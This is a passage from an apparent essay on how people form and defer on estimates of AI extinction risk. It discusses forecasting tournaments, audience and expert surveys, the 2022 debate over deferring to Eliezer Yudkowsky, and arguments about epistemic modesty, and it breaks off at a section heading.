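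By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, recalled that its researchers had expected discussion to bring the forecasts together, but participants disagreed about AI extinction nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

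People who simply drift towards the numbers around them would have converged more than the tournament's participants did. Becker and colleagues' volunteers moved about a third of the way towards their neighbours' answers after seeing them once. If both camps in the tournament had moved a third of the way towards each other, the gap between them would have shrunk by two-thirds. It hardly shrank at all, even though the participants had months, saw other people's reasons as well as their numbers, and had money at stake.

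The tournament provides good evidence that experts and superforecasters did not herd towards each other, but much weaker evidence about herding within each group. Participants spent the first round of discussion with their own group, and one later wondered whether strong team identities had made everybody more stubborn. People who adopted their view from those they trust may be especially hard to persuade with arguments from those they don't. The experts also had social ties from before the tournament, since about 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The superforecasters' final answers were spread too widely for them all to have copied one figure, but a dozen people in a team could still have influenced each other. Comparing the spread within each team before and after its discussion would help show whether they did.

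Several participants gave more practical reasons for the deadlock. One said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that they felt no connection to a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted to set up calls because they had rarely seen anyone change their mind in a comment thread. According to a commenter on the announcement, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Some participants may therefore have stuck to their estimates because they were tired and had stopped reading each other's notes, which would have prevented herding as well as persuasion.

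### What the two camps got wrong about each other

Karger and colleagues think that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and found this easier on distant questions because they would not be embarrassed by the outcome. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were. Two forum users made the opposite mistake with Bensinger's survey, expecting their colleagues to be less worried than they turned out to be. Among Karger's participants, those who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower risks themselves.

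People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. Copying a famous number for AI would not produce this pattern, so general outlook or temperament probably plays some part. One commenter suspected that experts who agree to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are already unusually open to strange ideas.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well on them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about existential risk, so there is no good way to tell which camp should have changed its estimates.

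The median forecast was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation. Under the identity from the Zurich experiment, a plain average's advantage over the typical individual equals the spread of the forecasts, and a median usually behaves similarly. Participants must therefore have kept a good deal of useful disagreement on the short-term questions, even after months of reading each other's work. Nobody can tell whether they also did so on extinction.

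### A closer attempt at agreement

The institute wondered whether the tournament's format was to blame. Morris described plans for smaller "adversarial collaborations", in which each side would have to show that it understood an argument before replying to it. One method was the ideological Turing test, where a person tries to state the opposing case well enough to pass for someone who believes it. The two sides would also agree in advance on cruxes, which are questions that will be settled in the next few years and whose answers would change their minds about the long run. The tournament had been poor at finding these. Worried and unworried participants gave similar forecasts on many short-term questions, so the answers would favour neither side.

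*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports the results of a collaboration among 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. The worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. They found some cruxes (questions whose answers would shift their estimates), but expected even one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap by 2030.

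The two sides were much closer on the very long run. The worried group put the chance of extinction or other severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about this century, and the sceptics' 0.12% greatly understates their concern about AI.

People with firm, opposing views can therefore listen to each other for weeks without converging. This is reassuring about forecasters who arrive with settled opinions, but it provides little evidence about how they formed those opinions.

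### An evening at Harvard

People who are new to the subject change their estimates more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone, Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI causes human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, assuming that nobody does much to restrain AI companies.

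About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from about 51% to 57%. More than half gave the same answer twice. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The table leaves out the only person who had never heard of the topic.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
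| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the talk, so the difference between them arose during the evening. The drop among the experts came from two people and may be chance. The pattern among the rest is hard to explain by chance, since none of the 15 people who knew only a little lowered their estimate.

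The audience heard an hour of arguments, so this is evidence of influence but not necessarily of deference. The survey was anonymous, but a person who has just heard a warning about extinction may still feel some pressure to sound concerned. Soares, the speaker, was also one of the two researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which helps explain why they started at 51%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%.

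People also left more confident, with the average rising from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale and newcomers gaining the most. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but the students in Zurich also grew more confident after hearing from others, and their groups were hardly more accurate.

If the effect lasts, newcomers' first few conversations could strongly influence the community's estimates. Someone who enters the field through Soares may start 10 points higher than someone with the same evidence who enters through a sceptic. A year later, she may have read so much that nobody, including her, can tell how much of her P(doom) came from those first conversations.

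### Three rounds with 272 experts

A Delphi study is meant to let people learn from each other without the social pressure of a meeting. Participants fill in questionnaires privately, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) cites work by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which this kind of feedback made people more accurate than no feedback, and calls the Zurich result surprising for that reason.

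Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran the method with 272 AI experts from 37 countries from September to November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks, the experts split 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, considering only the next five years. In the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the anonymous reasons people had given.

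For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average estimate was a 21.5% chance of the worst level of harm if governments and companies carry on as they are. That level began at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction, so the figure isn't a P(doom).

After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for dangerous capabilities and for AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. They agreed more about who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for dealing with them. Saeri and colleagues counted one of these ratings as a consensus if at least 90% of the experts were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% chose the median itself. They didn't apply this rule to the probabilities of harm.

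However, the study compares the experts' final answers with each other, not with their first ones, so a consensus in the last round could have existed from the start. We therefore don't know whether seeing the charts brought people together. The data are public, so somebody could find out by comparing the spread of answers in September and November. The comparison should include only the 214 people who stayed to the end, because a group also looks more united if its outliers drop out. The result might understate how far people would normally move, since the later questionnaires came with each expert's earlier answers already filled in, and it was easiest to leave them unchanged.

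### Asking before people talk

Lorenz and colleagues concluded that it is worth collecting estimates before people have influenced one another. Private answers are easy to get before a discussion but nearly impossible to recover afterward. Suppose Nadia's five colleagues privately put the risk at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%. After an afternoon of discussion, they all give estimates between 15% and 25%. A funder who sees only the second set will think the team has more or less settled the question. With both sets, the funder can ask the person who started at 2% what changed her mind. If she can name an argument, the group has learned something, but if she felt silly being so far below everyone else, her 2% should probably still count.

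People can still discuss their estimates after answering privately. Becker and colleagues' evenly connected groups became more accurate after seeing their neighbours' average answers, an improvement that could be measured only because participants had first answered on their own. The organiser can record a private estimate, let people discuss, record another, and publish both. The first estimate should stay anonymous, and people should know this in advance. Otherwise they may start to adjust their answers before the discussion begins, as the students in Zurich seem to have done.

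A Delphi study could also separate persuasion from deference at little extra cost. After the first round, the organisers would show half the participants only the group's reasons and the other half only its estimates.

Even with a private round, someone who has worked in AI safety for ten years and heard hundreds of estimates cannot give a truly independent answer, because the round only removes the influence of the other people in the room. Fellowships and introductory courses could collect more independent estimates by adding a question to their application forms, since many applicants have not yet discussed the subject with people in the field. Applicants would need to be sure that their answers would not affect their chances of getting in.

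## The dispute over deferring to Eliezer Yudkowsky

Most people who join the AI safety community soon learn that Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone. He has worked on the danger for more than twenty years, and his essays drew many others into the field. In 2022 members of the community argued publicly and at length about how much weight people who haven't worked out their own estimates should give to his.

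### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay on LessWrong that people usually call "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (how to make AI reliably pursue what its makers intend) and that survival was unattainable. Since doubling the chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%", he proposed helping humanity to die with slightly more dignity instead. He measured dignity on a logarithmic scale, so a project earns one point each time it doubles the odds of survival:

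$$\text{dignity gained} = \log_2 \frac{\text{odds of survival with the project}}{\text{odds of survival without it}}.$$

Raising the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02% is worth one point, and so is raising it from 50% to 67%. Someone who sees almost no hope can therefore still tell useful work from useless work.

The April Fool's Day date left some readers unsure whether Yudkowsky was serious. A colleague at MIRI checked with him and explained that the title and the closing exchange about the date were jokes, but his pessimism was real.

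The essay was mostly about how to behave in a doomed world, and Yudkowsky explained why he expected doom in another essay about two months later. Some replies did not debate his estimate either. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish assumed for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed, and objected to the essay's attitude, which he found demotivating.

### Garfinkel's case

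In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel, whose answers to Carlsmith's six premises had multiplied out to 0.4%, put the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He thought Yudkowsky's arguments were well worth reading, and noted that Yudkowsky often warns against too much deference.

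Garfinkel worried that an exaggerated P(doom) would lead people to neglect other dangers, including others from AI. It could also make community members anxious and isolated, and make the community look like a cult to potential recruits. He later added the small risk that someone with very gloomy views would do something drastic and harmful. He was most concerned about newcomers, who may defer readily to famous people without knowing how much opinions in the field vary.

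Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's past predictions. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology, the power to build things atom by atom, would arrive by 2010, and thought it virtually certain that someone would misuse it. He wanted superintelligent AI to arrive first. As Garfinkel understands it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first tried to build AGI itself. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute sponsored a new programming language, Flare, whose developers expected it to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

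In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a few programmers who find some deep insight, write an AI in a basement, and set off an intelligence explosion when it starts to reprogram itself. Hanson asked about economic growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week, or a factor of a hundred billion billion. Yudkowsky answered that this might fit only the last stage, after the AI had nanotechnology. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, and Garfinkel thought AI's later development fitted Hanson's side better. (Hanson also praised Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end.)

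Garfinkel's remaining examples concern Yudkowsky's confidence in his own arguments. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. The arguments of that time usually assumed a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, a premise many researchers have since come to doubt. Garfinkel said that arguments with such gaps couldn't justify so high a number, though he did not claim that the conclusion was false. He made a similar complaint about coherence arguments, which use theorems about consistent preferences to predict how advanced AI will behave. As far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

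### Old mistakes and chosen mistakes

One commenter compared the nanotechnology example to digging up somebody's high-school essays. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and in the 2001 forecast itself he called it "only a guess". Garfinkel replied that very few 20-year-olds conclude that a new technology will soon kill everyone and then spend years running an organisation to prevent it. He also found the old belief strikingly similar to Yudkowsky's present one.

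A prediction stays on a forecaster's record even if they later disown it, but they should get credit for learning from it. In a later essay, Yudkowsky wrote about "a certain teenaged futurist" who had expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. The commenter read this as a plain admission that the young Yudkowsky hadn't known about cognitive biases or about putting probabilities on forecasts. Garfinkel had wanted something more specific, such as an account of how those mistakes had changed Yudkowsky's forecasts about AI.

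Garfinkel had warned readers that he had cherry-picked the list, which makes it much weaker evidence. Suppose a good judge is wrong in 10% of predictions and a poor judge in 30%. If a critic picks two of someone's predictions at random and both turn out wrong, the evidence favours "poor judge" by 9 to 1. But if the critic searches through a hundred predictions for two mistakes, he will almost certainly find them whether the judge is good or poor, so finding them is almost no evidence of poor judgement.

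Garfinkel later explained that he had found the examples while reading old papers and mailing lists to learn the history of the field. He had come to think that a dramatic, overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. A career has only a few guiding beliefs, so a list of those would be much stronger evidence than two mistakes out of a hundred. But he wasn't sure he could defend that description, so he dropped it and called the examples cherry-picked.

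The critics also denied that the later examples were mistakes. The commenter who objected to the nanotechnology example still expected sudden progress and put the chance of doom above 50%. Later events have partly supported both sides of the 2008 debate. AI companies have needed enormous amounts of computing power, contrary to the idea that AI could be built in a basement. But METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which would be a modest version of the feedback Yudkowsky described.

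### Does being early make someone reliable?

In the discussion under Garfinkel's post, Richard Ngo said he thought the method was unfair to original thinkers. He argued that most people without embarrassing predictions have never made a big claim about the future, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" in a new field. He also thought people underestimate how hard it was to come up with the case for AI risk. Another commenter considered Yudkowsky the best person in the world to listen to about AGI between roughly 2004 and 2014, though on reflection they put Nick Bostrom slightly ahead. They also thought Yudkowsky was badly overconfident, and advised people to move towards his estimates without adopting them.

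Garfinkel agreed that pioneers usually deserve some extra weight. But the first person to take a theory seriously isn't always the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to the theory, and they may have accepted it early because they were more confident than the evidence justified. Sceptics who later accept the theory have at least shown that they can change their minds.

Ngo's strongest evidence was that effective altruists had moved a long way towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. This would be impressive if they had examined the arguments independently and found them sound. To the extent that they were deferring to him, using the shift as a reason to defer would count his opinion twice.

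### Deferring on ideas and deferring on numbers

The most useful part of the exchange was about which questions people should defer on. Ngo argued that deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously, because there are far too many to examine them all. An original thinker is valuable for this even if his probabilities are poor. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but thought this gave people little reason to believe his numbers. By 2022 nearly everyone in the community already took AI risk seriously and needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

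Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, supported Garfinkel on this point with the example of a funder choosing between AI and biosecurity. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic saves humanity only if humanity also survives AI, so the value of that work is proportional to the chance of surviving AI.

| P(doom) the funder accepts | Value of the pandemic work, compared with a world without AI risk |
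|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% |

Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky's figure was 99.99%. Ngo guessed that it was about 95%, and that the higher number left out what Yudkowsky calls miracles, ways his picture of the problem might turn out too gloomy. Even at 95%, a funder who accepts the figure should value the pandemic work one-nineteenth as much as a funder who accepts 5%.

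Ngo replied that a funder shouldn't take one number from Yudkowsky and ignore the rest of his worldview. Yudkowsky also seems to think that extra money for AI safety would achieve little, which weakens the case for moving the biosecurity budget there. Ngo preferred to correct Yudkowsky's views for overconfidence and then give them substantial weight. As an example, he supposed that Yudkowsky was 90% sure of the claims behind his research, and that Ngo and everyone else put them at 10%. A funder might halve Yudkowsky's figure and give the result 30% of the weight:

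$$0.3 \times 0.45 + 0.7 \times 0.10 \approx 0.2.$$

The funder's estimate would be about 20%, twice as high as without Yudkowsky but far below his 90%. Shah objected that estimates of how much good an action does can differ by factors of thousands between the two worldviews, which this calculation leaves out. They eventually discussed giving each worldview a share of the budget, to be spent on what is important according to that worldview. Shah pointed out that the weights would still matter, because cutting one worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget.

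"Correcting for overconfidence" is also ambiguous. Halving a 90% probability of catastrophe gives 45%. Halving the log odds, the scale Yudkowsky used to measure dignity, reduces the odds from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, or 75%. With a starting figure of 99%, the two methods give about 50% and 91%. Two funders could therefore correct for the same overconfidence and put the chance of survival at about 50% and 9%.

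Ngo also suspected that Yudkowsky states his independent impression while many others state their all-things-considered view. Yudkowsky would then sound overconfident next to them even if his reasoning were no worse than theirs. If people defer to those who sound moderate, they will tend to choose people who are themselves deferring.

### What Garfinkel took back

After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote a long list of second thoughts. He conceded that his main conclusion lacked support, because the post had given evidence against Yudkowsky's reliability but had hardly tried to weigh it against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insight. He would now either defend that conclusion properly or present the post only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's estimates. He also wished he had explained how he chose his examples. He would add caveats to the example about coherence arguments or drop it,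 because commenters had shown him a more favourable reading of what Yudkowsky meant.

He still thought that Yudkowsky tends towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should openly discuss the track records of influential thinkers. He also thought that some of his critics had confused influence with accuracy. If Yudkowsky had never published anything and his readers had got the same ideas some other way, he would have had no influence, but Yudkowsky's judgment would have been just as good.

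### What other predictions can reveal about this one

Shortly before Garfinkel's post, the LessWrong user Jotto999 argued in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) that Yudkowsky had no meaningful forecasting record, which would require enough forecasts to rule out luck, all made in advance with numerical probabilities and unambiguous outcomes. Yudkowsky had mocked the forecasters on Metaculus for being slow to see the obvious, but had not published forecasts that anyone could compare with theirs. He had written that naming particular years was harmful, and that his probabilities might be "stupider" than his intuitions. Jotto999 credited him for betting with the economist Bryan Caplan and agreeing to a bet with Paul Christiano.

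The same standard also weakens Garfinkel's list. One participant complained that critics were saying both that Yudkowsky had no record and that he had a bad one. Yudkowsky's nanotechnology and AGI forecasts had dates but no probabilities. Suppose the two forecasts were independent. If he had privately given each a 60% chance, the probability of both failing would be 16%, which is ordinary bad luck. If he had given each 95%, it would be 1 in 400.

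Failed predictions of extinction have a further weakness as evidence. Nobody would survive to record a correct one, so every extinction prediction whose deadline has passed looks mistaken, however sensible it was. The forecast that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 is more informative, because it could have come true without killing everyone.

Jotto999 argued that good results on three-year questions about AI would still be worth having, since people who do badly on those are unlikely to do well on thirty-year ones. Doing well on short-term questions does seem a reasonable minimum requirement. But short-term accuracy did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk in the 2022 tournament, so a good score would not have shown which side to believe. A long record could show whether events Yudkowsky calls 90% likely usually happen about 70% of the time. It would be weaker evidence about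 his P(doom), which depends on arguments about machines that nobody has built yet.

### The argument returns in 2025

In November 2025 the LessWrong user TsviBT, who had once followed Yudkowsky into decision theory, wrote in *The problem of graceful deference* that deferring to him had harmed the field. TsviBT still considered Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on existential risk from AGI. But in TsviBT's view, people had made the same mistake together because they trusted the same person, a pattern TsviBT called a "distributed correlated failure". They had put too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build AGI.

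This can happen even with a good leader. Suppose ten researchers each choose a direction for their work, and the field needs only one of them to choose well. If all ten follow a leader who is right 70% of the time, the field fails 30% of the time. If they choose independently and each is right only 60% of the time, the field fails about 0.01% of the time. Each researcher would therefore improve her own chances by deferring, even though the field would be much more likely to fail if they all did.

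TsviBT wanted people to say when they were deferring and to stay open to approaches they wouldn't pursue themselves, but not to stop deferring altogether. Saying so wouldn't by itself make the research more varied, because ten researchers who openly follow Yudkowsky are still all working on the same thing. But a funder who knows why they chose it can pay somebody else to try another approach.

Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer, doubted in the comments that Yudkowsky had been such a good strategist. He listed mistakes that he had found obvious at the time and had argued against in posts and comments. In his view, Yudkowsky had tried to solve the problem by building safe AI without worrying enough that this would inspire others to build AI too. Yudkowsky had also thought a small team could win that race while doing the extra work of making its AI safe, had expected quicker progress on hard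 problems such as decision theory, and still paid too little attention to dangers other than an AI takeover. Wei Dai also blamed him for writing so confidently that people deferred too much, and for not explicitly pushing back when they did. Garfinkel, by contrast, had credited Yudkowsky with often raising concerns about deference.

Wei Dai thought that anyone planning a career in AI safety could have learned enough to judge these questions for themselves. TsviBT answered that each question was hard enough to take up a whole career, and that a young person starting out couldn't master them all. TsviBT had told dozens of newcomers to defer less, but thought some deference would always remain.

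Wei Dai and TsviBT partly misunderstood each other. Wei Dai took the praise of Yudkowsky as a reason to defer to him, while TsviBT meant that deference had gone badly even with the best person available. They also disagreed about Yudkowsky's skills. Wei Dai thought he was good at explaining the background to strategic questions but less good at choosing a strategy, so people had trusted him on the wrong thing. TsviBT thought that being good at explaining the background was strong evidence of being good at choosing a strategy. Wei Dai also offered to look up what he himself had written at the time, which would help show how much of his list is hindsight.

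This exchange was about strategy, so it applies to P(doom) only by analogy. A shared mistake about P(doom) could do similar damage if it led everyone to neglect the same precautions.

### Did his number move other people's?

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether Yudkowsky's P(doom) changed other people's estimates. Respondents to Clarke's survey often named him, but they were answering a question about timelines. A few people have described deferring to him on the risk of catastrophe, but their accounts don't show how common this is.

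Garfinkel's main evidence was the reaction to "Death with Dignity". The essay contained no significant new arguments, and he couldn't imagine a similar one by anyone else having nearly as large an effect. One reader said it had brought them to tears, and another said that the essay and a technical report had together convinced them to start working on alignment. But people can be upset by a frank statement of what they already believe. Some may also have treated the essay as news, since the founder of MIRI was reporting that its research had failed. Anyone who changed their estimate for that reason was responding partly to evidence.

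The answers from the 2026 summit put a rough limit on his direct influence there. Suppose each attendee averaged a private view with Yudkowsky's, taken here as 99%, and gave his a weight of *w*. Even an attendee whose private view was zero would then have answered 99*w* per cent, so

$$w \le \frac{\text{answer}}{99\%}.$$

A quarter of the published answers were at or below about 14%, so those attendees can't have given Yudkowsky more than about 14% of the weight, and the person who answered 5% can't have given him more than about 5%. The true weights could be zero. These limits also leave out people whom his arguments persuaded, and people who came to the summit only because his writing had drawn them into the field.

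The closest thing to an experiment on deference is the Harvard talk by Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but that audience heard arguments as well as a conclusion. "Death with Dignity" would have made a better test because it gave readers a far more extreme estimate with little new argument. Bensinger had surveyed people in the field eleven months before it appeared. Repeating the survey with the same people a month afterwards would at least have shown whether their estimates rose.

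## When deferring is justified

The argument about Yudkowsky concerned one man's reliability, and nobody has time to investigate everyone they listen to that thoroughly. People need a general way to decide how much to trust those who have thought about AI for longer than they have. Philosophers, economists and forum writers have proposed several, which lead to very different estimates of P(doom).

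### The case for modesty

Gregory Lewis made one of the most demanding proposals for deference in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), arguing that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally good judge.

Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees. They have told each other all their reasons for thinking a tree is or isn't an oak, but Adam still puts the probability that it is at 80% and Beatrice at 40%. Oliver, who knows nothing about trees but knows that the two are equally reliable, should say 60%. If they disagreed like this about ten thousand trees, he would do better by taking the midpoint each time than by always siding with one of them. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so Lewis thinks they should say 60% too. Adam may feel that Beatrice is missing something about the shape of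 the leaves, but she feels the same about him.

Lewis argues that Adam's 80% already sums up what he has seen of the tree, so moving to 60% doesn't ignore that evidence. If Adam then goes back up a little because the leaves still look like oak leaves to him, he counts the leaves twice.

Nadia moved halfway from her own 5% to her colleagues' 25%. If she has nine colleagues who are as capable as she is, Lewis's rule would take her to 23%. If they are better informed than she is, she should move even further. Lewis compares an amateur with a sundial to an expert with an atomic clock. The amateur should use the expert's time rather than average the two readings.

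He expects people to object that the experts are biased, and asks how the objectors are any better. Someone who dismisses AI safety researchers as victims of groupthink has to show that her own circle is less prone to it. Someone who dismisses the sceptics because they haven't read enough has to explain why the well-read sceptics remain unconvinced. Someone who thinks she has a decisive new argument should publish it and see how many experts change their minds. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, months of argument changed few minds on either side, so by this test neither side's arguments were as decisive as its members thought.

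Lewis admits that most philosophers who study disagreement reject the strong modesty he proposes, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and be less modest. He makes an exception for beliefs about modesty itself, and calls the exception inelegant.

### Reporting one number and acting on another

If everyone followed Lewis's advice and announced their adjusted estimates, the group would pool its knowledge less well. Suppose Charlie also looks at the tree and privately thinks 40%. The three private views (80%, 40% and 40%) average 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% after hearing Adam, Charlie averages 80%, 60% and his own 40%, and gets 60%. This gives Adam's opinion one and a half times its proper weight, because Beatrice's 60% already reflects it.

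Lewis therefore recommends that people tell others their own impressions but base their decisions on the modest estimate. Nadia would say "5%" in a survey but choose her job as if the risk were 23%. This also lets people work on ideas that are probably wrong. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who argues publicly for his own theory of monetary policy but thinks that a dictator, even Sumner himself, should carry out the consensus policy.

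Without some arrangement like this, each person has a reason to do too little independent thinking. A commenter on the forum copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* built a model in which complete deference gives an individual the best guess until the group is about 78% deferent, a figure that depends on the model's assumptions. Above that level, individuals do better by mixing in some of their own judgment. The group ends up far more deferential than would be best for its accuracy, because everyone would rather use the others' independent thinking than contribute their own.

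The earlier model, in which people state their P(doom) one after another, supports the same conclusion. In that model, 100 heavily deferential estimates were worth only about eight independent ones, so a newcomer should give her own fresh reading of the evidence about a ninth of the weight, rather than the 1/101 she would give it if she treated all the estimates as independent.

Lewis thought that effective altruists and the rationalists around LessWrong were too quick to overrule outside experts and too deferential to a few of their own thought leaders, to whom they showed "agreement approaching fawning obeisance". If he was right, a newcomer who wants to be modest about P(doom) should begin by listening to more people outside the community.

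### When an amateur can overrule an institution

That same year, Yudkowsky published *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book against modesty. He attacked a broader set of attitudes than Lewis's version of modesty, as a commenter noted when Lewis posted the essay on LessWrong under the name Thrasymachus.

The opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, describes Yudkowsky's belief that the Bank of Japan was badly hurting the economy by creating too little money. A friend asked how he could know better than the bank's experts. He pointed to incentives. Traders can make fortunes by correcting a mistaken share price, so he wouldn't try to predict a 5% move in Microsoft's shares. The Bank of Japan's governors got no bonus if the economy grew, and no outsider could profit by correcting their policy, so a mistake there could last for years. Less than a month later, the bank came under new leadership and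 set out to double the money supply. Real growth then rose to 2.3%.

Yudkowsky calls this example cherry-picked. He took his criticism of the bank from economics bloggers he had decided to trust, rather than working it out himself. One of them was Scott Sumner, who thinks a dictator should follow the consensus. Nobel laureates had also criticised the bank. A modest person who happened to pick the right experts could have reached the same conclusion.

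People estimating P(doom) don't have a share trader's incentives. A person who correctly bets on extinction can't collect the winnings, and one who correctly bets against it may wait most of a century for them. So by Yudkowsky's own test, no group's consensus on the question deserves the trust he gives to a share price, whether the group is worried researchers or sceptical economists. But the test doesn't show that any particular consensus is wrong. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky warned sloppy readers that "you will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it".

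He also argued that modesty has absurd results, since most people believe in a god and a modest atheist should therefore move most of the way towards their view. Lewis's published estimates are 10% for the existence of a god and 0.5% for the resurrection of Jesus. He discounts the number of believers because they didn't reach their beliefs independently. This seems reasonable, but it requires him to judge how other people came to their beliefs. Lewis concedes that modesty then starts to look like ordinary independent reasoning.

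In practice, Yudkowsky defers too. He once spent two months writing a lesson on sunk costs, although his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to improvise one with volunteers and see what happened. The lesson failed, and he became hesitant to disagree with her once she had heard his reasons, because she had been right where he had expected to know better. Estimates of P(doom) provide no comparable evidence about whose judgment to defer to.

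### What a borrowed belief lacks

*Dangers of deference* (TsviBT, 2022) lists ways that deferring does harm even when the person deferred to is right. Someone who defers gets an opinion without the details that produced it, so they can't plan with it or revise it correctly.

Suppose two colleagues each put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25%. One mainly fears that training will teach AI systems to deceive people, and the other that governments will race to build weapons. If someone then invents a reliable lie detector for AI, the first colleague should lower her estimate a lot and the second hardly at all. Someone who had adopted the 25% from one of them without asking why wouldn't know how much to change it, or which kind of safety work would help.

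TsviBT thinks deferring discourages people from learning. If Nadia will adopt her colleague's number anyway, she has little reason to read the next report. Groups that defer also explore fewer possibilities, a danger TsviBT returned to in 2025.

Followers may copy a belief that the leader doesn't hold. They often infer a leader's beliefs from the leader's actions, or take a public relations statement at face value. Anyone who deferred to the survey respondent who understated the chance of early advanced AI in conversation would have adopted a timeline that the respondent didn't believe.

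One reader objected that deferring to others on some beliefs saves a great deal of effort and probably makes people right more often, at least if they defer to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. Another suggested deferring mostly about what is worth investigating. This reader thought that when someone a researcher trusts is confident of a surprising claim, the researcher should ideally make a note to look into it and keep her own estimate unchanged until she has.

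### Deferring with less harm

Nobody can investigate everything, so TsviBT's *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025) offers practical advice on deferring. People first have to notice when they are doing it. Signs include thinking of an idea together with the name of the person who holds it, being unable to recall the evidence for it, and feeling nervous about saying the opposite.

People who notice that they are deferring should say so. TsviBT ranks original work as the most respectable way to hold an opinion, followed by open deference, which is respectable enough, and then by pretending not to defer. If someone criticizes a view that a person has openly adopted from someone else, she can refer the critic to her source and explain what would make her stop trusting that source. She remains responsible for the belief and can withdraw her trust at any time.

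It also helps to distinguish one's own judgments from those adopted from others. TsviBT gives the example of a person who would normally say "I think AI alignment is hard". It would be more accurate for her to say that all the experts whose writing makes sense to her call it hard, and that she hasn't tried it herself. Her listener then learns that her own contribution was to judge which writing made sense. Anyone who adjusts a probability for other people's opinions should also give the unadjusted probability, which is close to Lewis's advice.

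People sometimes don't need to defer because their decision doesn't depend on the disputed question. If Nadia would take the same safety job whether the risk of catastrophe were 2% or 50%, she doesn't need to decide whose estimate to believe before accepting it.

TsviBT has mentored many newcomers to AI safety and watched them go around workshops asking established people what was important to work on. TsviBT tried to make them see that they were adopting a consensus to defer to, but "never really figured out how". This suggests that good advice about deference may not be enough, because newcomers to a field most need to recognise when they are deferring and have the least practice at it.

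### Whose consensus

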